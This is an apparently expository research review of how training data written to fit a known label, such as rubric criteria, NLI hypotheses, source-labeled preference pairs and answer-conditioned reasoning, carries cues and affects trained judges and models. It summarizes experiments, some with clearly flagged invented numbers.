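*PReMISE* (2026) audited a 20-criterion rubric from *Auto-Rubric* (2025), the text-only method on which *Auto-Rubric as Reward* builds. On average, only 3 percent of the criteria, or fewer than one, applied to a given prompt. The rubric still had a preference accuracy of 68.7 percent, which its criteria can hardly explain. Presumably the judge decided many of the preference pairs by its own default.

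### What the filter does to the most useful pairs

A consistency filter is meant to remove bad rubrics, but it also removes good ones that the judge fails to follow. The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the label contradicts the filtering judge's default preference in 200 of them. Every rubric correctly supports its label. The judge follows the rubric 60 percent of the time and otherwise applies its default preference.

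All 800 pairs that agree with the default pass, because following the rubric and ignoring it lead to the same verdict. Of the 200 contrary pairs, only the 120 in which the judge followed the rubric pass. The filter therefore discards 80 pairs with sound rubrics, and contrary pairs fall from 20 percent of the data to 13 percent (120 of 920).

In general, if q is the share of contrary pairs and f is how often the judge follows the rubric, their share after filtering is

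qf / (1 − q + qf)

| How often the judge follows the rubric | Contrary pairs kept, out of 200 | Their share of the filtered data | Score of a judge that ignores every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 7% | 93% |
| 60% | 120 | 13% | 87% |
| 90% | 180 | 18% | 82% |
| 100% | 200 | 20% | 80% |

The filter therefore keeps the useful pairs only if the judge already does what the data should teach. The last column assumes that the judge being trained has the same default as the filtering judge. If so, filtering makes ignoring the rubric a better strategy. When f is 60 percent, a judge that ignores the rubric scores 80 percent on the original data and 87 percent on the filtered data.

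The effect on training follows from the loss. If a judge gives the labeled response probability p, the loss is −log p, and a small increase in that response's log-odds lowers the loss in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the judge initially gives its default choice a probability of 80 percent, which matches the unfiltered data. The 800 agreeing pairs push that probability up with a total strength of 800 × 0.2 = 160, and the 200 contrary pairs push it down with a strength of 200 × 0.8 = 160. These cancel out, so the judge can't lower its loss by raising or lowering that probability across all pairs, and can improve only by using the rubric. After filtering, 120 contrary pairs remain, and their downward push is only 120 × 0.8 = 96. The judge can then also lower its loss by giving its default a higher probability.

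A follow rate of 60 percent is plausible, at least for older models. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a dataset of human preferences, wrote principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels by default and 66 percent when given the principles. If the principles supported every label and the model otherwise used its default, it would have followed them in (66 − 27) / 73, or about 53 percent, of the cases where they conflicted with its default. The true rate was probably higher, because a few principles can't account for every label. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, stayed at chance. Current models may follow criteria more reliably, in which case a filter that uses these models would lose fewer contrary pairs.

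The filter can also accept bad rubrics. If the judge would pick the long reply about leaves without a rubric, one stating that the user likes the color green could pass. In a real dataset, the filter can therefore keep worthless rubrics when the labeled preference matches the judge's default choice and reject sound ones when it doesn't.

Rewriting failed rubrics, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does, keeps more of the contrary pairs. If each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of success, all but about one of the 200 would pass within six attempts. But repeated rewriting selects any wording that gets the judge to the known answer, whether it makes the criterion clearer or gives away the winner.

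The judge in *C2* (2026) first labels a rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, it decides without any rubric it labels misleading. This is a reasonable defense against bad automatically written rubrics, but the judge might also reject a criterion from a real user with unusual wishes because it conflicts with the judge's default.

### How a backward-written criterion can still pass a fair test

A criterion can be true even if a model wrote it after seeing the verdict. Scientists often form a hypothesis after looking at their data, then test it on new data. Suppose a model looks at one person's choice and writes that the person wants detail. If that criterion helps predict the person's next 50 choices, it describes something real about them, even if it began as a guess.

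The test has to be able to fail, however, and accuracy on new pairs isn't enough by itself. A good test would have these features:

1. The criterion's wording is final before its writer sees any of the new responses.
2. The test pairs haven't gone through a consistency filter. In the example above, a judge that ignored every rubric would score 87 percent on filtered pairs.
3. The same judge also sees the same pairs with no criterion, and with an unrelated criterion of similar length. The unrelated criterion shows whether working through any list at all makes the judge more careful.
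4. The results include a separate score for pairs on which the judge picks the loser when it has no criterion. Some of those verdicts would change on a second run anyway, so the unrelated criterion is the right baseline here too.

The existing experiments meet some of these conditions. OpenRubrics writes its test rubrics without seeing the responses, but it mainly compares a trained judge with an untrained one. In CDRRM, the rubric writer sees both test responses, so high accuracy is better evidence that the system works as a whole than that any one criterion is true.

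*Auto-Rubric as Reward* comes closer. It fixes its merged rubric before testing and runs the same judges with and without it. The gains of 1.7 to 6.3 points are decent evidence that the rubric helps on new pairs. Testing an unrelated rubric too would show how much of the gain comes from the merged rubric's content. The transfer experiment hints that content matters, because Gemini scored 1.7 points higher with its own rubric than with Qwen's, although both list sensible criteria for images.

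Findeis and colleagues recommend testing criteria on labels that contradict a model's own preferences, because a model that already agrees with the labels has little room to improve. On the original labels, the principles didn't improve GPT-4o's agreement. When they reversed the labels, the principles raised agreement from 27 to 66 percent. A larger test, with 324 pairs for writing the principles and 324 for testing them, gave a similar rise, from 34 to 61 percent. The model must have used the principles, since its default preferences conflicted with the reversed labels.

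Reversing every label is still a fairly easy test of criterion-following. A model could reverse most verdicts by applying one broad principle, such as choosing the less helpful answer, without weighing detail against brevity or accuracy against tact. A harder test would apply both criteria that agree with the default and criteria that oppose it to the same pair of responses.

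## What telltale cues remain in text written to fit a label?

When a model writes a criterion to fit a verdict, the wording can reveal the verdict. Researchers have studied this kind of problem most closely in natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true.

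The best-known dataset for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), contains about 570,000 pairs. Paid online workers made it by backward generation. They received a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one to fit each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses say that there are at least three people on the dock (entailment), that she sells the sticks to provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for them (contradiction).

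### Guessing the label from half the example

Labeling a hypothesis should require its premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran a partial-input test, which hides part of the input. They trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases of the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for guessing.

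The classifier succeeded because the workers had habits in how they wrote for each label. To write something true, they often made the caption vaguer, so "animal," "outdoors" and "at least" were signs of entailment. To write a neutral sentence, one that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad." Contradictions often contained "nobody" or "no," or described people sleeping, which is incompatible with most activities shown in photos. Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60 percent of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The instructions may have started some of these habits, since their example of entailment changed two dogs running through a field to animals outdoors.

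Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models trained on both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. However, the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. A model that copied the classifier would have scored zero on them, so the models must have used the premise to some extent.

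### Language models leave stronger cues

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the workers' instructions to language models instead. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B each wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. The researchers then trained classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, on the hypotheses alone. The table shows how often each classifier was right on new hypotheses from each source.

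| Classifier trained on hypotheses by | Tested on human workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The label was easier to guess from hypotheses written by any of the three models than from those written by people. GPT-4's hypotheses had the strongest cues, even though Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of its labels and 92.7 percent of the human ones when they checked 300 pairs from each source.

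The cues also carried over from one source to another. The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on hypotheses from GPT-4 than on new ones from people, which suggests that GPT-4 used many of the same strategies as the human workers, but more uniformly. So switching to a different generator won't necessarily remove a cue.

Their fuller account, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), lists words that appeared with one label at least 80 percent of the time:

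| Label | Human workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | humans, least, activity | person, outdoors, individual |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first | friends, enjoying, practicing |
| Contradiction | sleeping, nobody, couch | swimming, pool, reading |

"Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. The phrase is a sensible way to contradict a caption about hiking, and each such example is correct, so the problem is visible only across the dataset. Some of Llama's cue words, such as "someone" for neutral, came straight from the example in the prompt.

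A classifier given only the ten most informative words scored above 60 percent on each model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on the human ones. One likely reason is that the human hypotheses came from many workers with different writing habits, whereas a single model with a single prompt produces similar wording repeatedly. These models are now old, and newer ones may vary their wording more.

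### A cue in the data may not be a cue in use

High accuracy on a partial-input test shows that the data contain a cue, but a model trained on the full input may still have learned to use the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and edited the premise by hand so that the label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the edited one. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

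RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been trained on both sentences from the original SNLI data. It gave the new correct label between 76 and 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42 percent of the time when neutral was changed to entailment. It averaged about 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary test set, so the cues probably still affected some answers. But the model had mostly learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was enough to label about 70 percent of the ordinary test examples. Using the premise helped it label the other 30 percent correctly, much as using the criterion helps a judge on pairs that contradict its default.

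Different models can also learn different cues from the same data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns, such as the presence of "never," and kept those that predicted a label in MultiNLI. Another model then edited examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If a classifier trained on MultiNLI became less confident in the associated label, it had been using the pattern. BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Classifiers trained to distinguish positive from negative reviews used none of the patterns found in their data.

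### Changing the premise to remove the cue

Deleting examples that contain a cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a cue for the other labels. They suggest balancing cues across labels instead.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) removes such cues by keeping the hypothesis and rewriting the premise. The phrase "nobody is" appeared 1,784 times in the SNLI training hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction." For hypotheses with phrases like this, GPT-5-mini made a small edit to the premise so that a different label applied, and two models had to approve the result. For "The boys are outside," the new premise put the boys on a trampoline inside. Each hypothesis then appeared once with each of two labels,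 so its wording alone could no longer predict which was correct.

A small model trained on ordinary SNLI data got both versions right in 63.5 percent of test pairs. Further training on the edited pairs raised that share to 81.0 percent but lowered accuracy on the original test set from 89.4 to 84.1 percent. Mixing a fresh sample of original data into each round of training kept the gain, with 88.4 percent accuracy on the original test set.

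But GPT-5-mini also wrote the new premises to fit a label, so they too may contain cues, such as frequent use of "inside" or "alone." The test pairs came from the same process, so a model that learned such cues would also score well on them. A classifier trained only on the premises would show whether these cues exist.

### Preference pairs labeled by their source

Developers sometimes label preference pairs without comparing the responses. They have a large and a small model answer the same prompt and automatically mark the large model's answer as chosen, so the label is fixed before either response exists. The label is usually right, but any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that a classifier can recognize which model wrote a text with high accuracy, and often needs only the first few tokens to do better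 than chance.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one habit predicts the label. Let p₁ be the share of the large model's responses that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and p₂ the share of the small model's. A classifier picks the response with the feature, or guesses if both or neither have it. If the two models write independently and p₁ is larger, its accuracy is

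½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)

If 70 percent of the large model's answers have bulleted lists and 30 percent of the small model's do, the classifier is right 70 percent of the time. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't change this. An overall average can also hide the cue. If the large model uses more lists for math and fewer for code, the differences may cancel out, but a model that can tell math from code can still use both.

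Length was a strong cue in some of the pairs they examined and almost absent in others:

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |
| Many models, ranked by a judge | Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |

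Formatting distinguished chosen from rejected responses even where length did not. On grade-school math problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as bold type and hash marks, leaving out length. It scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time for one pair of generators and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. One of these was an OLMo 2 pair whose responses differed little in length. These results cover only math, where formatting may be unusually regular.

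Other cues, such as agreement with the user, are harder to count. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) note in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that a reward model can learn to reward agreement when the chosen responses mostly agree with the user.

Another way to fix the label in advance is to have one model answer both the real prompt and a corrupted version, and to label the second answer as rejected. Nobody appears to have published similar measurements for these pairs. Using one model should weaken the cues from the source, but corrupting the prompt could add others. For example, if corrupted prompts are vaguer, their answers may be shorter.

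### What these pairs do to the trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly DPO can amplify a small, consistent difference. The starting model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4.

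The same tendency can be useful when the responses differ in quality. Geng and colleagues labeled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that was already about as good as the 3-billion-parameter one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the Tülu 3 preference data, built with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same Qwen responses gave 62.9, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of the labels based on model size, so this comparison doesn't show how much either set of labels taught the model about source.

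Curci and colleagues got much worse results with pairs from just two models, which lowered a small OLMo 2 model's average score over four benchmarks by 0.1 points. Pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.8 points. During training, models learned to separate chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the two-model data, but this didn't lead to better benchmark scores.

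This pattern fits the idea that the models were learning the source, but the datasets also differed in their responses and ranking method. In a more direct test, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but the results stayed well below those with judge-ranked data. They did not remove individual cues and retrain. The two groups also used different generators and trained different models, so it is unclear when labeling by size works.

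Correctness may matter less than one would expect from the labels, even when one model writes both responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested DPO on pairs of math answers in all four combinations of right and wrong. Each combination raised accuracy from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. The model evidently learned something other than which answer was correct, though not necessarily a spurious cue.

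Safety training seems more sensitive to where the responses come from. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of responses to harmful requests, then measured how often the models gave fully harmful answers to 100 test requests. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. A simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, and the training loss fell close to zero within a few steps. In two other datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses, from six models' responses in one dataset and from the trained model's own in the other.

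| Trained model | GPT-4o's response over its own | Best over worst from six models | Best over worst of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 26% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 40% | 29% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because a reward model chose the labels in both. Mixing sources still made the models less safe in that comparison. The larger gap between the first two columns may also reflect worse labels, since the first dataset was built without checking that GPT-4o's response was the safer one. Performance on general benchmarks hardly differed.

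Wang and colleagues looked for the cue in a similar dataset, which took its chosen responses from an existing collection. A model trained on it gave harmful answers 51 percent of the time. The rate was 49 percent when they matched average lengths, 60 percent when they removed stray formatting, and 53 percent when they matched relevance. So either the model used a subtler cue, or models learn safety better from their own responses.

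Experiments that deliberately add a cue give clearer evidence of causation. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to a Llama model's training data. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and for 5 percent of the DPO prompts they made new pairs in which only the chosen response had the trait. These changes made the trained model show each trait more often.

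### From hypotheses to criteria

In judge training, the criterion corresponds to the hypothesis because it is written to fit the label, and the two replies correspond to the premise. The matching partial-input test would hide the replies and have a classifier predict the verdict from the criterion alone. This rubric-only test works well when a judge grades a single response as passing or failing.

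When there are two replies, a classifier that sees only the criterion can miss the cue entirely. If developers randomize the order of the replies, the first one wins half the time whatever the criterion is, so the classifier cannot beat 50 percent. The criterion may still reveal the winner by repeating a phrase from one of the replies.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this problem with code words added to premises and hypotheses. When the hypothesis contained B, the word A in the premise meant entailment, C meant contradiction, and E meant neutral. A model that saw only B therefore learned nothing about the label, but one that saw both code words could determine every label.

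A better test for backward-written criteria would have a classifier predict the winning reply from the criterion and a few surface features of each reply, such as its length, its formatting and the words it shares with the criterion. Accurate predictions would reveal a cue, unless the criterion is about the predictive feature, as brevity is about length. Testing whether a trained judge uses the cue requires an edit like Srikanth and Rudinger's, such as rewording the criterion so that it keeps its meaning but no longer repeats a phrase from the winning reply.

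## What happens to a model trained on reasoning written toward a known answer?

A judge usually receives a backward-written criterion as input, but a model trained on backward-written reasoning has to write such reasoning itself. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning. The writer of the training data draws R from p(R | Q, A), while the trained model has to draw it from p(R | Q). Because the writer already knows the answer, it may leave out the search for it. The trained model then learns to imitate reasoning without a search, even though it has to find the answer itself.

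### Learning from questions the model got wrong

Zelikman and colleagues built STaR around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is now long obsolete. The method runs in rounds:

1. The model answers every training question, writing its reasoning first. About ten worked examples in the prompt show it how.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in a correct answer.
3. The model retries the questions it got wrong, with the answer as a hint. The researchers keep this reasoning too if it reaches the answer.
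4. They delete the hints, fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the result for the next round.

Without the third step, the model stops improving once it can't solve any new training questions. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Test | Trained on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
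|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

The GSM8K result is weak evidence about the effect of hints, because only 0.5 percent of the training questions had reasoning written with them. On CommonsenseQA, 8.5 percent did. With hints, the model learned from 87 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 70 percent without them. The gain may therefore come from the additional questions, which were also harder, rather than from the quality of the reasoning.

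Hints made the clearest difference in addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent, and the model improved on sums of several lengths at the same time. Without hints, it had to master each length before it made progress on the next. The fixed format required the model to write out every column's sum and carry, even when it was given the total.

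A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of good reasoning. The model sometimes wrote only that the answer must have a certain property, that one option had it, and that this option was therefore correct, without explaining why the option had the property. Zelikman and colleagues left open when and why hints improve learning.

### Confidence after training on successes

Training only on reasoning that succeeded might also make a model overconfident. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own answers to competition math problems were correct, and compared the probability the models gave to "yes" with how often the answers were right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent.

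In one study of six models, STaR made calibration much worse only for Qwen3-4B, whose average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 9 to 27 points. For the other five models, the gap changed by less than 3 points in either direction. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that STaR consistently makes calibration worse.

EpiCaR also uses the failed attempts, training the model both to solve problems and to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attempt is correct. Compared with STaR, this made all six models better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in four models and grew in the two smallest. However, the version of STaR used for comparison appears to have left out the hints, so these results concern training on successful attempts rather than on reasoning written toward a known answer.

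### Measuring how much the answer steers the reasoning

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of a visible answer directly. A large Qwen model drafted responses to requests from Chatbot Arena and improved them over several rounds. A small Qwen model then received each request with its whole response as the "answer" and wrote reasoning that could have led to it. The researchers used three measures of anchoring, which is how much this reasoning depended on the visible answer.

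**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It leaves out words from the question and gives rare words more weight.

**Trajectory anchoring** is how much easier the next token of the reasoning is to predict with the answer in view. For reasoning of T tokens, it is

(1/T) Σₜ [ H(next token | Q, R before t) − H(next token | Q, A, R before t) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, 1 bit when two are, and 0 when the next token is certain. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday in southern Europe, and the response recommends Lisbon. Three words of the reasoning might look like this:

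| Next word | Uncertainty without the answer | Uncertainty with the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Atlantic" | 1 bit (Atlantic or Mediterranean) | 0 | 1 |
| "Lisbon" | 2 bits (four cities) | 0 | 2 |

Trajectory anchoring averages 1 bit over these words. "Atlantic" contributes to the score even if the response never uses the word, so reasoning can depend on the answer without any lexical anchoring. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues calculated the difference at five points in each piece of reasoning rather than at every token.

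**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. If the answer's tokens average 2 bits of surprise given the question alone, and 1.9 bits given the question and the reasoning, the score is 5 percent. Sound reasoning should also make its answer more predictable, so a high score is not always a fault.

To compare the measures, the researchers rescaled them to a 0–100 scale. For trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, reasoning written without the answer scores 0, and the median of the four methods in the table is 50. They averaged the lexical scores differently, so these reference points don't apply to the lexical column.

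| Instructions to the writer, which sees the answer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to reach the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Also hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Also hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

### Why hiding the answer may not help

Telling the writer not to give the answer away slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring. This happened both with a prompt that repeated the instruction three times and with a stronger version that threatened punishment "by the Almighty Ruler." With the milder prompt, the average difference in entropy before rescaling rose by about 10 percent, from 0.315 to 0.347.

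In the holiday example, a writer that can't say "Lisbon" might describe a hilly capital on the Atlantic with old yellow trams. Fewer words match the response, but the answer determines several words instead of one.

Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which brings the bear to mind. A model that must avoid the answer may likewise have to keep track of it. The researchers suggest ways to test this, such as measuring how much the model attends to the answer as it writes, but they have not run the tests.

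A simpler possibility is that trajectory anchoring rises because the reasoning hints at the answer instead of stating it, even if the writer relies on the answer no more than before. Both predictions in the formula use the reasoning so far. Once the reasoning states the answer, a model that was never given the answer can use it too, so the difference between the predictions shrinks for the words that follow. If the reasoning only hints at it, the difference can persist for as long as the model cannot infer the answer.

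The increase is also not very robust. On Qwen3-8B, the milder prompt raised the score only from 49.6 to 50.8. On the original model, two other variants labeled as suppression scored slightly below the ordinary prompt, at 0.304 and 0.299 before rescaling.

Peng and colleagues have withdrawn one version of the claim. They first used entropic anchoring, a measure based on how uncertainty rises and falls during the reasoning, and reported that telling the writer to hide the answer increased it. When they repeated the analysis with an answer-blind baseline, the increase disappeared for the milder prompt and was small for the stronger one. They also found that the measure depended heavily on length, and replaced it with trajectory anchoring. The conference abstract of *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* still contains the old claim. The evidence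 supports a weaker claim, that telling a writer to hide the answer does little to make its reasoning independent of that answer.

### Writing an outline first

In the researchers' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, the writer sees the question and answer, produces an outline, or skeleton, and then turns it into full reasoning. Each line of the outline has one of eight labels, such as "planning," "inference," "evaluation" or "backtrack," and a short description of what to do. The description should leave out results, so "calculate the ratio" is fine but "calculate 0.5" is not.

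For the holiday question, the outline might say to identify what the traveler cares about, compare destinations on cost and weather, check the season, and make a recommendation, without mentioning or hinting at Lisbon.

An outline can convey only limited information about the answer. Choosing one of eight labels conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten labels convey at most 30, plus whatever the descriptions and the number of steps reveal. This limit applies only to the outline, because the writer can still see the answer during the second step, and the answer could influence every sentence.

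Whether the method reduces anchoring therefore has to be tested, and all three scores fell in the experiment. The reasoning still led to the right kind of response in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 99.4 to 99.6 percent for the other methods, so the lower scores don't just reflect off-topic reasoning.

The outline may not account for all of the improvement. Its prompt is much longer than the others and also tells the writer to discuss criteria and uncertainties, and to derive the response instead of restating it. Peng and colleagues do not report a stricter test, which would hide the answer during the second step so that information could get through only in the outline.

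Models sometimes skipped labels or put results in the outline, so the researchers also created a distilled version. They fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of outlines and reasoning, then used it to write the training data for smaller models.

### How the trained models performed

The researchers trained several models on reasoning for 100,000 chat requests. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard uses a model to judge answers to difficult requests, and MultiChallenge tests instruction-following over long conversations. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 consists of 30 competition math problems.

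| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Answer visible | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

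Training on ordinary reasoning data written with the answer visible cut a smaller model's AIME score from 21 of 30 problems to 10. The distilled outline method recovered about three of the eleven lost problems. Qwen3-32B lost less, falling from 73.3 to 56.7 percent, and reached 59.2 percent with the distilled method.

Writing the whole outline before the reasoning seems to help. When the researchers mixed the outline and the reasoning, the distilled method's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for ordinary answer-visible data.

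It is less clear that lower anchoring explains the gains. Telling the writer to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on ArenaHard and GPQA-Diamond and lower only on MultiChallenge. The distilled method also changes more than anchoring, since its data come from a specially trained teacher whose training examples began as reasoning from a stronger model.

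The drop in AIME scores doesn't show that seeing the answer was harmful either, because no model in that comparison was trained on reasoning written without the answer. Peng and colleagues point out that the training data lacked competition-level mathematics. The reasoning was also short. In their analysis of anchoring, explanations written from an outline averaged 356 tokens and ordinary answer-visible ones were only slightly longer, whereas a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens for a competition problem. Training such a model on 100,000 short explanations of chat responses could weaken its mathematics whether or not they were written with the answer visible.

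They compared answer-visible data with forward reasoning on ArenaHard, using 16,000 requests. Forward reasoning scored 45.2 and answer-visible reasoning scored 44.0. With another teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These differences are small. Both outline methods beat forward reasoning in both settings, scoring 48.2 and 55.1 in the first. So on open-ended requests, reasoning written with the answer in view can be better training data than reasoning written without it.

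### The same math problems with and without the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison missing from the AIME results. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same math problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept 935 problems for which both versions reached the correct answer, then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of reasoning.

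| Test | Trained on answer-blind reasoning | Trained on reasoning written toward the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The untrained model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on the answer-blind data did not hurt performance, while training on the other data lowered the score by 16 points. The drop was about 20 points on the hardest MATH-500 problems, and there was no drop on the easiest. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, the differences were within the noise.

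Reasoning written toward the answer was shorter, but its length doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers cut the answer-blind reasoning to the same length, the model trained on it still scored 95.0.

Answer-blind reasoning also worked better when it came from other models. Qwen3-8B scored 93 to 94 percent after training on answer-blind reasoning from two unrelated models, but only 79 to 83 percent when those models wrote toward the answer. This suggests that the advantage doesn't arise only because Qwen3-8B learns best from text that resembles its own, though that may contribute, since its own answer-blind reasoning is exactly what it would write anyway. Seven more models trained on their own reasoning all scored higher with the answer-blind version, by between 1 and 30 points.

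One of those seven supports the doubts about the earlier AIME result. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 77.8 to 65.8 percent on MATH-500 after training on reasoning it had written without seeing the answer, and to 64.6 percent when it had seen the answer. Almost all of the loss therefore came from training on its own reasoning, and seeing the answer added only 1.2 points.

### What the writer does with the answer

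Showing the answer did much less harm when the instruction changed:

| Instruction | MATH-500 score after training |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer visible, write reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| Answer visible, derive it from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer visible, two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

The request to justify the answer therefore caused most of the loss. The third instruction resembles the prompts that failed to reduce trajectory anchoring in Peng and colleagues' experiment, but it also requires the writer to work the answer out. That is reasonable for a math problem with a short answer, but it is much less clear how to "derive" a particular 500-word response to a chat request.

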